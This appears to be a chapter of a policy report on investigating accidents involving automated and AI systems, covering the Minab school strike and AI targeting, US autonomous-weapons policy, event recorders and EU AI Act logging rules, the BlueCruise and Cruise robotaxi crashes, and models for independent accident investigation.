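Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He added that the use had not broken the company's rules because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. He may be reading Anthropic's policy correctly, but his statement does not show how good the human's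 information was or how long the decision took.

The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In June, when asked about the strike, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". Members of Congress publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

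Old data is the better-supported explanation because several accounts agree on it, and it would have misled even people who used no AI. AI may have made things worse by increasing the number of targets. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war. But checking 1,000 targets for two hours each would take 250 people a full eight-hour shift. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the target in Minab.

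More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check new information. A target will match an outdated record however carefully someone compares them. A recent satellite image might have shown the fence around the school, and a complete no-strike list would have given an officer grounds to refuse. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. Software that compared every target with recent images and independent maps would be one such feature, and AI could then help prevent these errors.

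### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot.

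The directive adds more specific duties to that phrase. The military must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Operators need training in the system's limits, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

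Some weapons are exempt from such review, including supervised defences that protect bases or vehicles carrying personnel from sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Patriot does much the same job, so this exemption covers the situation in which a supervisor has the least time. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on training and interfaces, which the Defense Science Board had found lacking.

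Minab shows a bigger gap in the directive. Maven recommends targets to people, who then decide whether to strike. If someone approved the school as a target and a missile flew where it was sent, the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon as the directive defines one. The directive's special reviews would not have applied, even if the software had done most of the target selection.

### A treaty or a flexible standard?

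States have debated autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under a convention that restricts particularly harmful conventional weapons. Since 2024 a group of government experts has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

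The General Assembly's resolutions on the subject are not binding. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. The United States voted in favour, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution in committee, which passed by 156 votes to 5.

The United States and China have made narrower statements. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Being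 "involved" could also mean anything from studying the evidence for an hour to pressing a button every minute.

Campaigners and many governments want a treaty that requires meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, a phrase also used in philosophical work on responsibility. They argue that a government can rewrite or waive its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. Each military also has reason to shorten human review if it expects its enemies to do so, and only a shared rule removes that pressure. Many supporters add that letting a machine choose which people to kill is wrong in itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting where, when and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate.

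The United States has long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". It argues that the laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that a weapon should be judged by whether it does what its commander intends. A person can exercise judgment in advance by choosing the target type, area and duration, and may then get a better result by letting a machine act alone in the last second. A strict requirement for human approval could also disable missile defences and outlaw weapons that might hit fewer civilians. Critics of a treaty add that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because a software update could turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one.

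The two sides are closer on missile defence than this suggests, because most proposals for a treaty would let a supervised system shoot at incoming missiles. They differ more sharply over weapons that target people. The argument for a binding rule is strong for these weapons, because waiting for a person's decision is less dangerous and a mistake is harder to excuse. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike on Minab, where by Anthropic's account a person made the final decision. To prevent a similar strike, governments would also have to regulate how militaries build target lists, how old the intelligence may be and who has the authority to remove a target.

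## What must an automated system record?

To explain an accident, investigators need to know what the system sensed, inferred and did, what it showed the overseer and how the overseer responded. They also need to know which software version was running. A company can update a whole fleet of cars within days, so a later test of the same car may test different software. Baltimore County's school district could say to the minute when its staff cancelled a false gun alert and when the principal reported it anyway, which let investigators find where the check had failed. Nobody has published such a record for the strike on Minab.

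### Recorders in cars, aircraft and hospitals

Existing recorders answer only some of these questions.

| Recorder | What makes it save data | How much it keeps | Main contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder in a US car | Airbag deployment or a sudden change of speed | 5 seconds before the crash, or 20 under a 2024 rule | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags | The owner, and others with consent, a court order or certain legal powers |
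| Recorder for conditional automation (UN Regulation 157) | A change of control, a takeover request, an emergency manoeuvre or a failure | At least 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | The event, its reason and time, and the software version | Depends on national law |
| Aircraft flight data recorder | Runs throughout the flight | 25 hours | At least 88 measurements on newer US airliners, including the positions of the controls | Accident investigators, and airlines for their own safety checks |
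| Cockpit voice recorder | Runs throughout the flight | 2 hours on many older aircraft, 25 on many new ones | Voices and alarms | Accident investigators, though US law bars them from publishing the sound |
| Infusion pump log | A key press, a new dose rate or an alarm | Varies by model | Settings, doses and alarms | The hospital, and often the maker |
| Hospital access log | Someone opens or changes a patient's record | Often several years | User, time and action | The hospital, and regulators or courts that demand it |

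A car's event data recorder provides good evidence of how the car moved, but it saves data only in a crash. It therefore keeps no record of a driver who took over in time to prevent one. Measuring how often oversight works requires records of those successes as well as the failures.

UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that shows whether the driver or the system was in control. It logs when the system was switched on or off, when the system prompted the driver to take over, and whether the driver did so by steering, braking or accelerating. The recorder doesn't have to keep camera images or a list of what the car detected, so it can show that the prompt came too late without showing why.

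A recorder doesn't help investigators if it overwrites the evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The crew landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency.

Hospital logs usually cover long periods but are scattered across several systems. One system may record when a radiologist opened a scan, and another may record what the AI tool reported, but neither shows whether the radiologist looked at the area the tool had highlighted.

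### Missing data in the BlueCruise crashes

No US rule requires a car to record whether partial automation was on. Ford voluntarily recorded some of this data, which gave the NTSB most of its evidence about the two BlueCruise crashes, but the data had large gaps.

In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module saved no data from the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards. A separate stream of BlueCruise data sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before impact. The evidence of where the driver was looking came from other parts of the car.

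In Philadelphia, the module did save data from the crash, but it was set up to keep only the last two seconds before impact, which limited what investigators could work out about the car ahead, which had just swerved out of the lane. The software also requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the car didn't record whether the driver received it. This made no difference in Philadelphia, because the warning would have come too late. In a slower accident, investigators might be unable to tell whether the driver ignored a warning or never received it.

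Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked about it. The data that Ford's cars routinely transmitted did not include whether the airbags had deployed, which would have been an obvious sign of a serious crash. The car in Philadelphia called the emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

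This affects the national statistics, because carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. Since 2021, US carmakers have had to report certain serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the incident. Tesla filed about 85% of these reports, and 83% of Tesla's reports list data transmitted by the car as the source. The NTSB's percentages imply that the share for all other carmakers combined is only about a quarter. At most two of Ford's 35 reports listed this source, and one of those involved a test vehicle.

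Tesla's large share is therefore poor evidence that its cars crash more often. Over half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers could keep themselves centred in a lane, which means many other cars have partial automation too. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

### What the NTSB wants cars to record

In March 2026 the NTSB asked the US regulator, NHTSA, to require every new car with partial automation to record at least:

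- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, or had refused to engage
- the alerts it gave the driver
- any faults in the partial automation and related systems, including emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring and lane centring

The NTSB also wants these cars to notify their maker automatically after any crash that the maker has to report.

With these data, police could quickly establish whether partial automation was on. The list is less useful for judging the driver. It does not expressly include where the driver was looking, what the car had detected or which software version it was running. The list includes alerts, but a rule would have to require the car to record the alert it actually gave, not just the command to give one. Otherwise the uncertainty in Philadelphia could recur.

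In 2024 NHTSA extended the period the basic recorder covers before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. That gives investigators about 200 readings of a car's speed instead of about 10. The longer period would have covered the whole 12 seconds for which the stopped Honda was in view in San Antonio. But the change added no data about automation, which the NTSB had asked for in 2017. NHTSA planned to take a first step towards a rule in 2024 but dropped the plan the following year.

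The European Union has required event data recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The recorders must record the state of the car's safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB points out that this would in effect capture partial automation, although the rules don't name it. EU law requires the data to be anonymous and lets national authorities obtain them only for accident research and analysis.

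### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale and help the deployer monitor it in use. Like Article 14, Article 12 starts to apply in December 2027. It doesn't apply directly to cars because they have their own safety law.

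The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include:

- when each use of the system began and ended
- the database it searched
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A hospital's AI tool could arguably comply with Article 12 if it logged its findings and errors but not what it displayed to the radiologist. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents the biometric list as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

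Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty.

Six months is often too short a time to keep logs in medicine. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers counted cancers diagnosed up to two years after a scan. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of what the AI reported long before some patients learned that it might have missed their cancer. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" should require a hospital to keep its logs longer in such cases, but the hospital has to draw that conclusion for itself.

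### Two unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to make these duties more precise. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act.

Under the 2025 draft of the international standard, available on CEN and CENELEC's page *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include the time, source, type, content and severity of an event. The events that trigger logging come from ordinary operation, automatic monitoring or human oversight. The system's documentation must justify the accuracy of the timestamps and specify what happens when the log's memory is full. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can store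 them securely.

The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers which events a provider must log to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act. It defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen, such as a warning that never appears or an overseer who never answers. If harm could be irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

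The draft defines traceability more narrowly than an accident investigator would want. Under its definition, a system is traceable if its logs let an authority or provider verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can meet both conditions and still show its overseer a misleading question.

Neither standard is finished. The international standard reached its final draft in spring 2026, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page still lists it at that stage. The European draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), now allow AI standards to skip a final vote if the comments are favourable, which could save some time. The European Commission must then review the standard before systems that meet it are presumed to comply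 with the Act. If publication slips by more than a few months, the duty will start without an approved standard.

### A sample log

Here is a log for an invented accident. A driverless car comes to a fire hose lying across a street, asks a remote agent for advice and then drives over the hose, which bursts and injures a firefighter.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.3 | Car, software 8.4 | Long object across the lane, "hose or cable", confidence 58% |
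| 14:02:07.9 | Car | Starts to brake |
| 14:02:10.4 | Car | Sends question 31 with a picture |
| 14:02:10.6 | Server | Assigns the request to agent 117 |
| 14:02:11.0 | Agent's screen | Displays "Is the lane clear of traffic?" and a picture in which the hose is visible |
| 14:02:15.5 | Agent's computer | Agent selects "Yes" |
| 14:02:15.7 | Car | Receives "Yes" and treats it as permission to drive over the object |
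| 14:02:16.5 | Car | Moves off |
| 14:02:19.2 | Car | Front wheels reach the hose |

The agent answered correctly, because there was no traffic in the lane. The fault was in question 31, which did not cover the hose.

Without the entry for 14:02:11.0, the log would show that the car detected a possible hose, sent a person a question about it, received a "Yes" and drove on. Three explanations would fit these entries equally well, even though the agent would look careless.

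| What the screen displayed | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A picture too dark or blurred for anyone to see the hose | Sensing fault |
| A clear picture with a question about something else | Bad question |
| A clear picture with "Is it safe to drive over this object?" | Human mistake |

The company might be able to look up the wording of question 31 later, but only if it has kept that day's version. The log must therefore include the exact words and picture the agent saw. In the Austin school bus case, such a record could help explain the agent's wrong answer.

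The complete log does not show how many requests the agent had handled that hour or whether the company penalised slow answers. Investigators would want to know both, even if the question had been clear.

### Explanations, clocks and tampering

The log above gives the car's conclusion, "hose or cable", but not how the car reached it. Investigators can learn more if the system also saves the input and the exact software version. They can run the same picture through the same neural network, then edit the picture to remove the glare or move the hose and see whether the answer changes. This shows what the decision depended on, though it doesn't give a reason as a driver's account would. Saving the network's internal values would be less useful, because they are a huge set of numbers with no obvious meaning.

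Storage also limits what a system can record. An eight-megapixel camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 720 megabytes of uncompressed data every second. Designers have to decide in advance what to keep, but according to the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, developers can't fully know what matters until the system is in use.

Inaccurate clocks can also mislead investigators. Suppose the clock on the agent's computer was half a second fast. The log would put the agent's answer at 14:02:16.0, which is 0.3 seconds after the car received it. Here the mistake is obvious, but a smaller error could reverse the order of two events without anyone noticing. Numbering the messages preserves their order even if the clocks don't match.

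A company under investigation often holds the only copy of the log and has a motive to change it. One protection is to give every entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing one entry then makes all the later codes incorrect. The company could still recalculate the whole chain without being detected, unless it regularly deposits the latest code with an outsider. The codes also cannot reveal events that the company never logged.

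### Workplace surveillance

The sample log also records how agent 117 works. An employer could use it to rank agents by speed, and an agent who knows this has a reason to answer before studying the picture. Cameras that monitor drivers raise the same concern for people who drive for a living.

Employers have a legitimate use for some of these data, since an overseer who approves everything within a second probably isn't checking. They can often find this pattern without names, by comparing teams or using codes that they link to a person only after an accident. There is a precedent in aviation, where pilots have long accepted cockpit microphones, partly because the law restricts how others may use the recordings.

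### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously saves what the machine's sensors detect and the relevant parts of its internal state. Without one, investigators may be unable to discover why a robot hurt someone, and the public is unlikely to trust robots. In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft standard for social robots, such as those that keep people company. The recorder it describes also logs the robot's movements and control decisions, and is meant for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

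Common recording requirements are harder to set for robots than for airliners because robots vary far more. Investigators know which measurements they need from any airliner, but a surgical robot and a warehouse truck have little in common. The 2022 draft partly reflects this by covering only one kind of robot. Still, nearly all robots could feasibly record a common core of time, software version, control status and messages to the overseer.

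Privacy is a harder problem. A companion robot that records continuously would capture the private life of its user, who may have dementia and be unable to consent. Overwriting the data every few hours unless something goes wrong would reduce the intrusion, but it would destroy the evidence of any harm that nobody notices in time. Makers may also resist disclosing control decisions that reveal how their products work.

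The word "ethical" can mislead too, because the recorder doesn't judge whether a decision was right or make the robot behave better. Its value depends on whether someone independent can read it, and most robot accidents have no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate them.

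## Who investigates an accident, and how?

When an airliner crashes, an independent body with no power to punish anyone investigates. Annex 13 to the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, makes prevention the sole purpose of the investigation and keeps it separate from proceedings over blame or liability. A pilot who expects prosecutors to use an interview has good reason to say little, and without that information another crew may make the same mistake.

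### The aviation model

The country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft can each send a representative with technical advisers. In the United States, the NTSB similarly names companies and agencies as parties, which supply engineers and data but do not decide the cause. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party.

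Parties to an investigation get early access to evidence that may count against them, and they can misuse it. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party after the company published its own account of a fatal crash during the investigation. But investigators often need the manufacturer's help, as the BlueCruise cases showed.

Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The preliminary report gives early facts and usually does not state a cause. In the United States, the final report states a probable cause and addresses each recommendation to a particular company or agency. US law bars using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

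The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, but the board tracks the responses and publishes its opinion of them, which puts some pressure on the recipients. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists six recommendations, the oldest from 2015, for which the board had rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable by 2021. Koopman still considers such recommendations valuable because they show the whole industry what it should be doing.

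### Other kinds of inquiry

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Two federal agencies are investigating, with different aims. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report published 39 days after the crash, names Waymo and the local police as parties to the investigation, which aims to prevent similar crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens a defect inquiry, which could lead to a recall, into whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school.

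| Inquiry | Main question | Possible result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What would prevent the next accident? | Public report and recommendations | Slow, and cannot enforce its advice |
| Regulator's defect inquiry | Is the product unsafe? | Recall or penalty | May neglect the regulator's own mistakes |
| Police inquiry | Did someone break the law? | Criminal charges | Often ends with the people at the scene |
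| Company's own review | Whatever the company asks | Internal changes, dismissals | The company sets the limits |

### The Cruise collision

The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023 led to a police inquiry, a defect inquiry and a company review. But the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page, updated in April 2026, does not list it among the board's completed or ongoing cases. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and from a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline.

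A pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal at about 9:29 p.m. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
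| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The sources disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent's summary suggests that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, citing a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The car instead sped up slightly. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet requires a deceleration of about 5.2 metres per second squared, or 6.9 if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

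The dragging is easier to explain. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software classified the crash as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, it didn't register this, so it drove on and dragged her. It stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

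### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

A contractor at the scene noticed blood two to three car lengths behind the Cruise robotaxi and photographed the trail. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in an online chat that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. Cruise had known about it for hours when it briefed federal and state regulators later that morning.

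| Audience | What Cruise gave them | How they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept failing during an online meeting, then a copy that afternoon | From the copy |
| California DMV | A video, though people dispute which one and how much of it played | From another agency, according to the DMV |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, without technical problems | They saw it and asked questions |
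| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call on 3 October | From a video on 19 October, after the commission demanded information |
| Reporters | A video that left out the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | From a city politician, through Forbes |

Cruise says it offered the utilities commission the video during the phone call, and some internal messages support this. Ashlyn Kong, the commission analyst who took the call, denies it in a sworn declaration.

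Cruise staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting record that a deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". When the video failed, nobody mentioned the dragging. The same lawyer then approved a draft of the written report that omitted it, although NHTSA's form called for details of what happened before, during and after the crash. The follow-up report ten days later omitted it too. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA on 3 November.

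The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles and lost its chief executive. The fines came later:

- $112,500 from the utilities commission, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days for which Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had originally offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.
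- $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, which also required regular reports on Cruise's operations, software updates and traffic violations.
- $500,000 to settle a criminal charge in November 2024.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Losing the permits and the public's trust did the company far more harm. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

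The inquiries also reached different conclusions about intent. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that staff meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Both findings can be true, because the law firm concentrated on the meetings and the charge concerned the written report. But the difference is a good reason not to rely on a company's own review. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and the firm did not interview regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

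### Applying CAST

A single root cause would explain these events poorly. As *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed a broader approach called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control rather than of reliable parts. CAST is the version for use after an accident. According to *AUDITA* (2026), it examines how and why the accident happened, not who was at fault.

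In this approach, a controller is any person, organisation or software that is supposed to keep something within safe limits. It acts on a picture of the situation that it builds from feedback. Accidents happen when that picture is wrong, or when controllers work against each other. A CAST analysis has five steps:

1. Define the loss and the hazard that led to it.
2. Map who or what controls whom, and the feedback each receives.
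3. For each controller, establish what it did and why this seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect several controllers, such as poor communication.
5. Recommend changes.

In the Cruise case, the two losses were the woman's additional injuries and the regulators' lack of accurate information. The third step follows, and some of the reasons in it are inferences.

| Controller | Feedback | Action | Why it seemed reasonable |
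|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Signs of a side impact, and a wrong map | Pulled over | Its designers wanted cars out of traffic after a minor collision |
| Remote assistance staff | Live video and sound, once the car was already moving | Classed the crash as minor, and apparently did not call emergency services | Unknown, because Quinn Emanuel could not interview them |
| Contractor at the scene | The trail of blood | Took photographs to the office instead of posting them in the usual chat | He followed an instruction that he thought protected the victim's privacy |
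| Executives | A short video without the dragging, and news stories that ignored the Nissan | Concentrated on correcting the press | The stories were wrong, and Cruise wanted to expand |
| Staff briefing regulators | A failing video and no questions about the dragging | Did not mention it | Showing a video and answering questions was normal practice |
| Paralegal writing the reports | Approval from superiors, and no updates in the incident database | Left the dragging out twice | He said he did not know about it when he filed the first report |
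| NHTSA officials | Cruise's summary and part of the video | Ended the meeting without asking about the dragging | They had no independent account of the crash |

Exponent acknowledged that the incident as a whole had no single root cause, but it named the root cause of the dragging as the software mistaking the impact for a side collision. Cruise's recall introduced an update that Cruise said would have kept the car still. The update was necessary, but the CAST table points to other problems it would not have fixed.

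Cruise's stalled cars had been blocking streets and angering city officials, which gave its engineers a reason to make cars clear the road quickly. Koopman suggests this may explain why Cruise let a car move by itself after hitting what could be a person. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. A general rule to wait would risk the kind of gridlock Waymo caused during San Francisco's blackout, but a rule only for cars that have just hit something would rarely block a street.

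Communication was also poor. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, when it had processed all the car's other data. The people who had seen or heard the most were contractors, and there was no reliable procedure for passing what they knew to the crisis team. The paralegal needed approval for the ten-day report only if he decided that something had changed, so this check was useless if he didn't know the important fact.

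CAST asks why each action seemed reasonable, which helps with an honest mistake but can also make a deliberate omission look like one. Some staff knew that the dragging mattered and kept quiet. Prosecutors had to ask about intent, which is a good reason to have both kinds of inquiry and to keep them separate.

### What companies must report

An investigator can only look into an accident that someone reports. These are the main duties in three systems.

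| | US Standing General Order on vehicle crashes | EU AI Act, Article 73 | US medical device reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers and operators of cars with partial or full automation | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
| What they report | Crashes above set thresholds, with automation on within 30 seconds of the crash | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | Deaths and serious injuries, and, for manufacturers, malfunctions that could cause them if repeated |
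| Deadline | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones involving driverless systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days in urgent cases, and 10 working days for hospitals |

When the Cruise crash happened, the American order required a first report within one day. An amendment extended the deadline to five days from June 2025. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed the formal report on the fifth day. The extra time may make reports more accurate, but it would not have helped at Cruise, where the relevant people already knew the facts.

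Article 73 requires providers to report as soon as they establish a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are outer limits, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. Providers must also investigate the incident. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes.

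The Act also covers harm that a system causes indirectly. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. For AI in medical devices, however, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law, because device law already covers injuries. In practice, Article 73 will take effect in December 2027, along with Articles 12 and 14.

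### Why report counts are not accident rates

Calculating an accident rate requires a complete count of accidents and a measure of use, such as miles driven or scans read. Accident reports often provide neither. The US Food and Drug Administration warns users not to calculate rates from its database of medical device reports. Many harms go unreported, some reports are duplicates, and a report does not prove that the device caused the harm.

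The number of reported crashes also depends on the reporting rules. Since June 2025, a crash involving partial automation no longer has to be reported just because a tow truck removed the car. A fall in reports after that date would therefore be weak evidence that safety had improved.

Even a complete count of incidents can be too small to show how safe a car is. Cruise described the October collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one injury in 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million, so the car could be very safe or rather dangerous. Incident reports are better for finding cases to investigate and spotting recurring problems than for estimating rates.

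### Investigators for British cars and hospitals

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 borrows from aviation by providing for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their job is to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability, and they can demand information and enter premises. The government plans to have the Act's full system running in the second half of 2027. The minister who appoints the inspectors also authorises the vehicles, so the inspectors will be less independent than the NTSB when an authorisation was a mistake.

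England has had an independent investigator for health care, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, since October 2023. It looks for risks across the health service and does not assign blame. The law largely prohibits it from disclosing what staff tell it in confidence. In July 2025, a review for the government recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. The move could reduce duplication and make it more likely that someone acts on the findings. But a nurse who overruled an AI tool, or failed to overrule it, may speak less freely to an investigator employed by the regulator.

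### A board for AI accidents?

Police facial recognition, school gun detectors and most robots have no such investigator. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. More recent work has focused on what such a body would need. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format with 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, argues that developers should keep an agent's activity logs and details of its tools for investigators.

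*AUDITA* proposes certified records of what multi-agent AI systems did. The same record would support both a blame-free investigation and a claim for damages. Using one record for both is more acceptable with machine logs than with interviews, because people may speak less candidly if a court could read what they say. The people who choose what to log might still become more cautious.

A general board could see patterns that cross sectors. A doctor, a police officer and a soldier may all take advice from the same language model, and three separate investigators might each treat its error as an isolated case. A general board could also have enough work for specialists in machine learning, which a single sector with a few serious accidents a year could not.

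Supporters of sector bodies can answer that the AI is often only part of the problem. In Baltimore County, people correctly cancelled the false gun alert, but the message did not reach the principal in time, so investigators needed to understand school procedures more than neural networks. The BlueCruise inquiry required knowledge of braking, roadworks and alcohol. A new board would have to build this kind of expertise in every field, as well as the legal powers and trust that the NTSB has built up since 1967.

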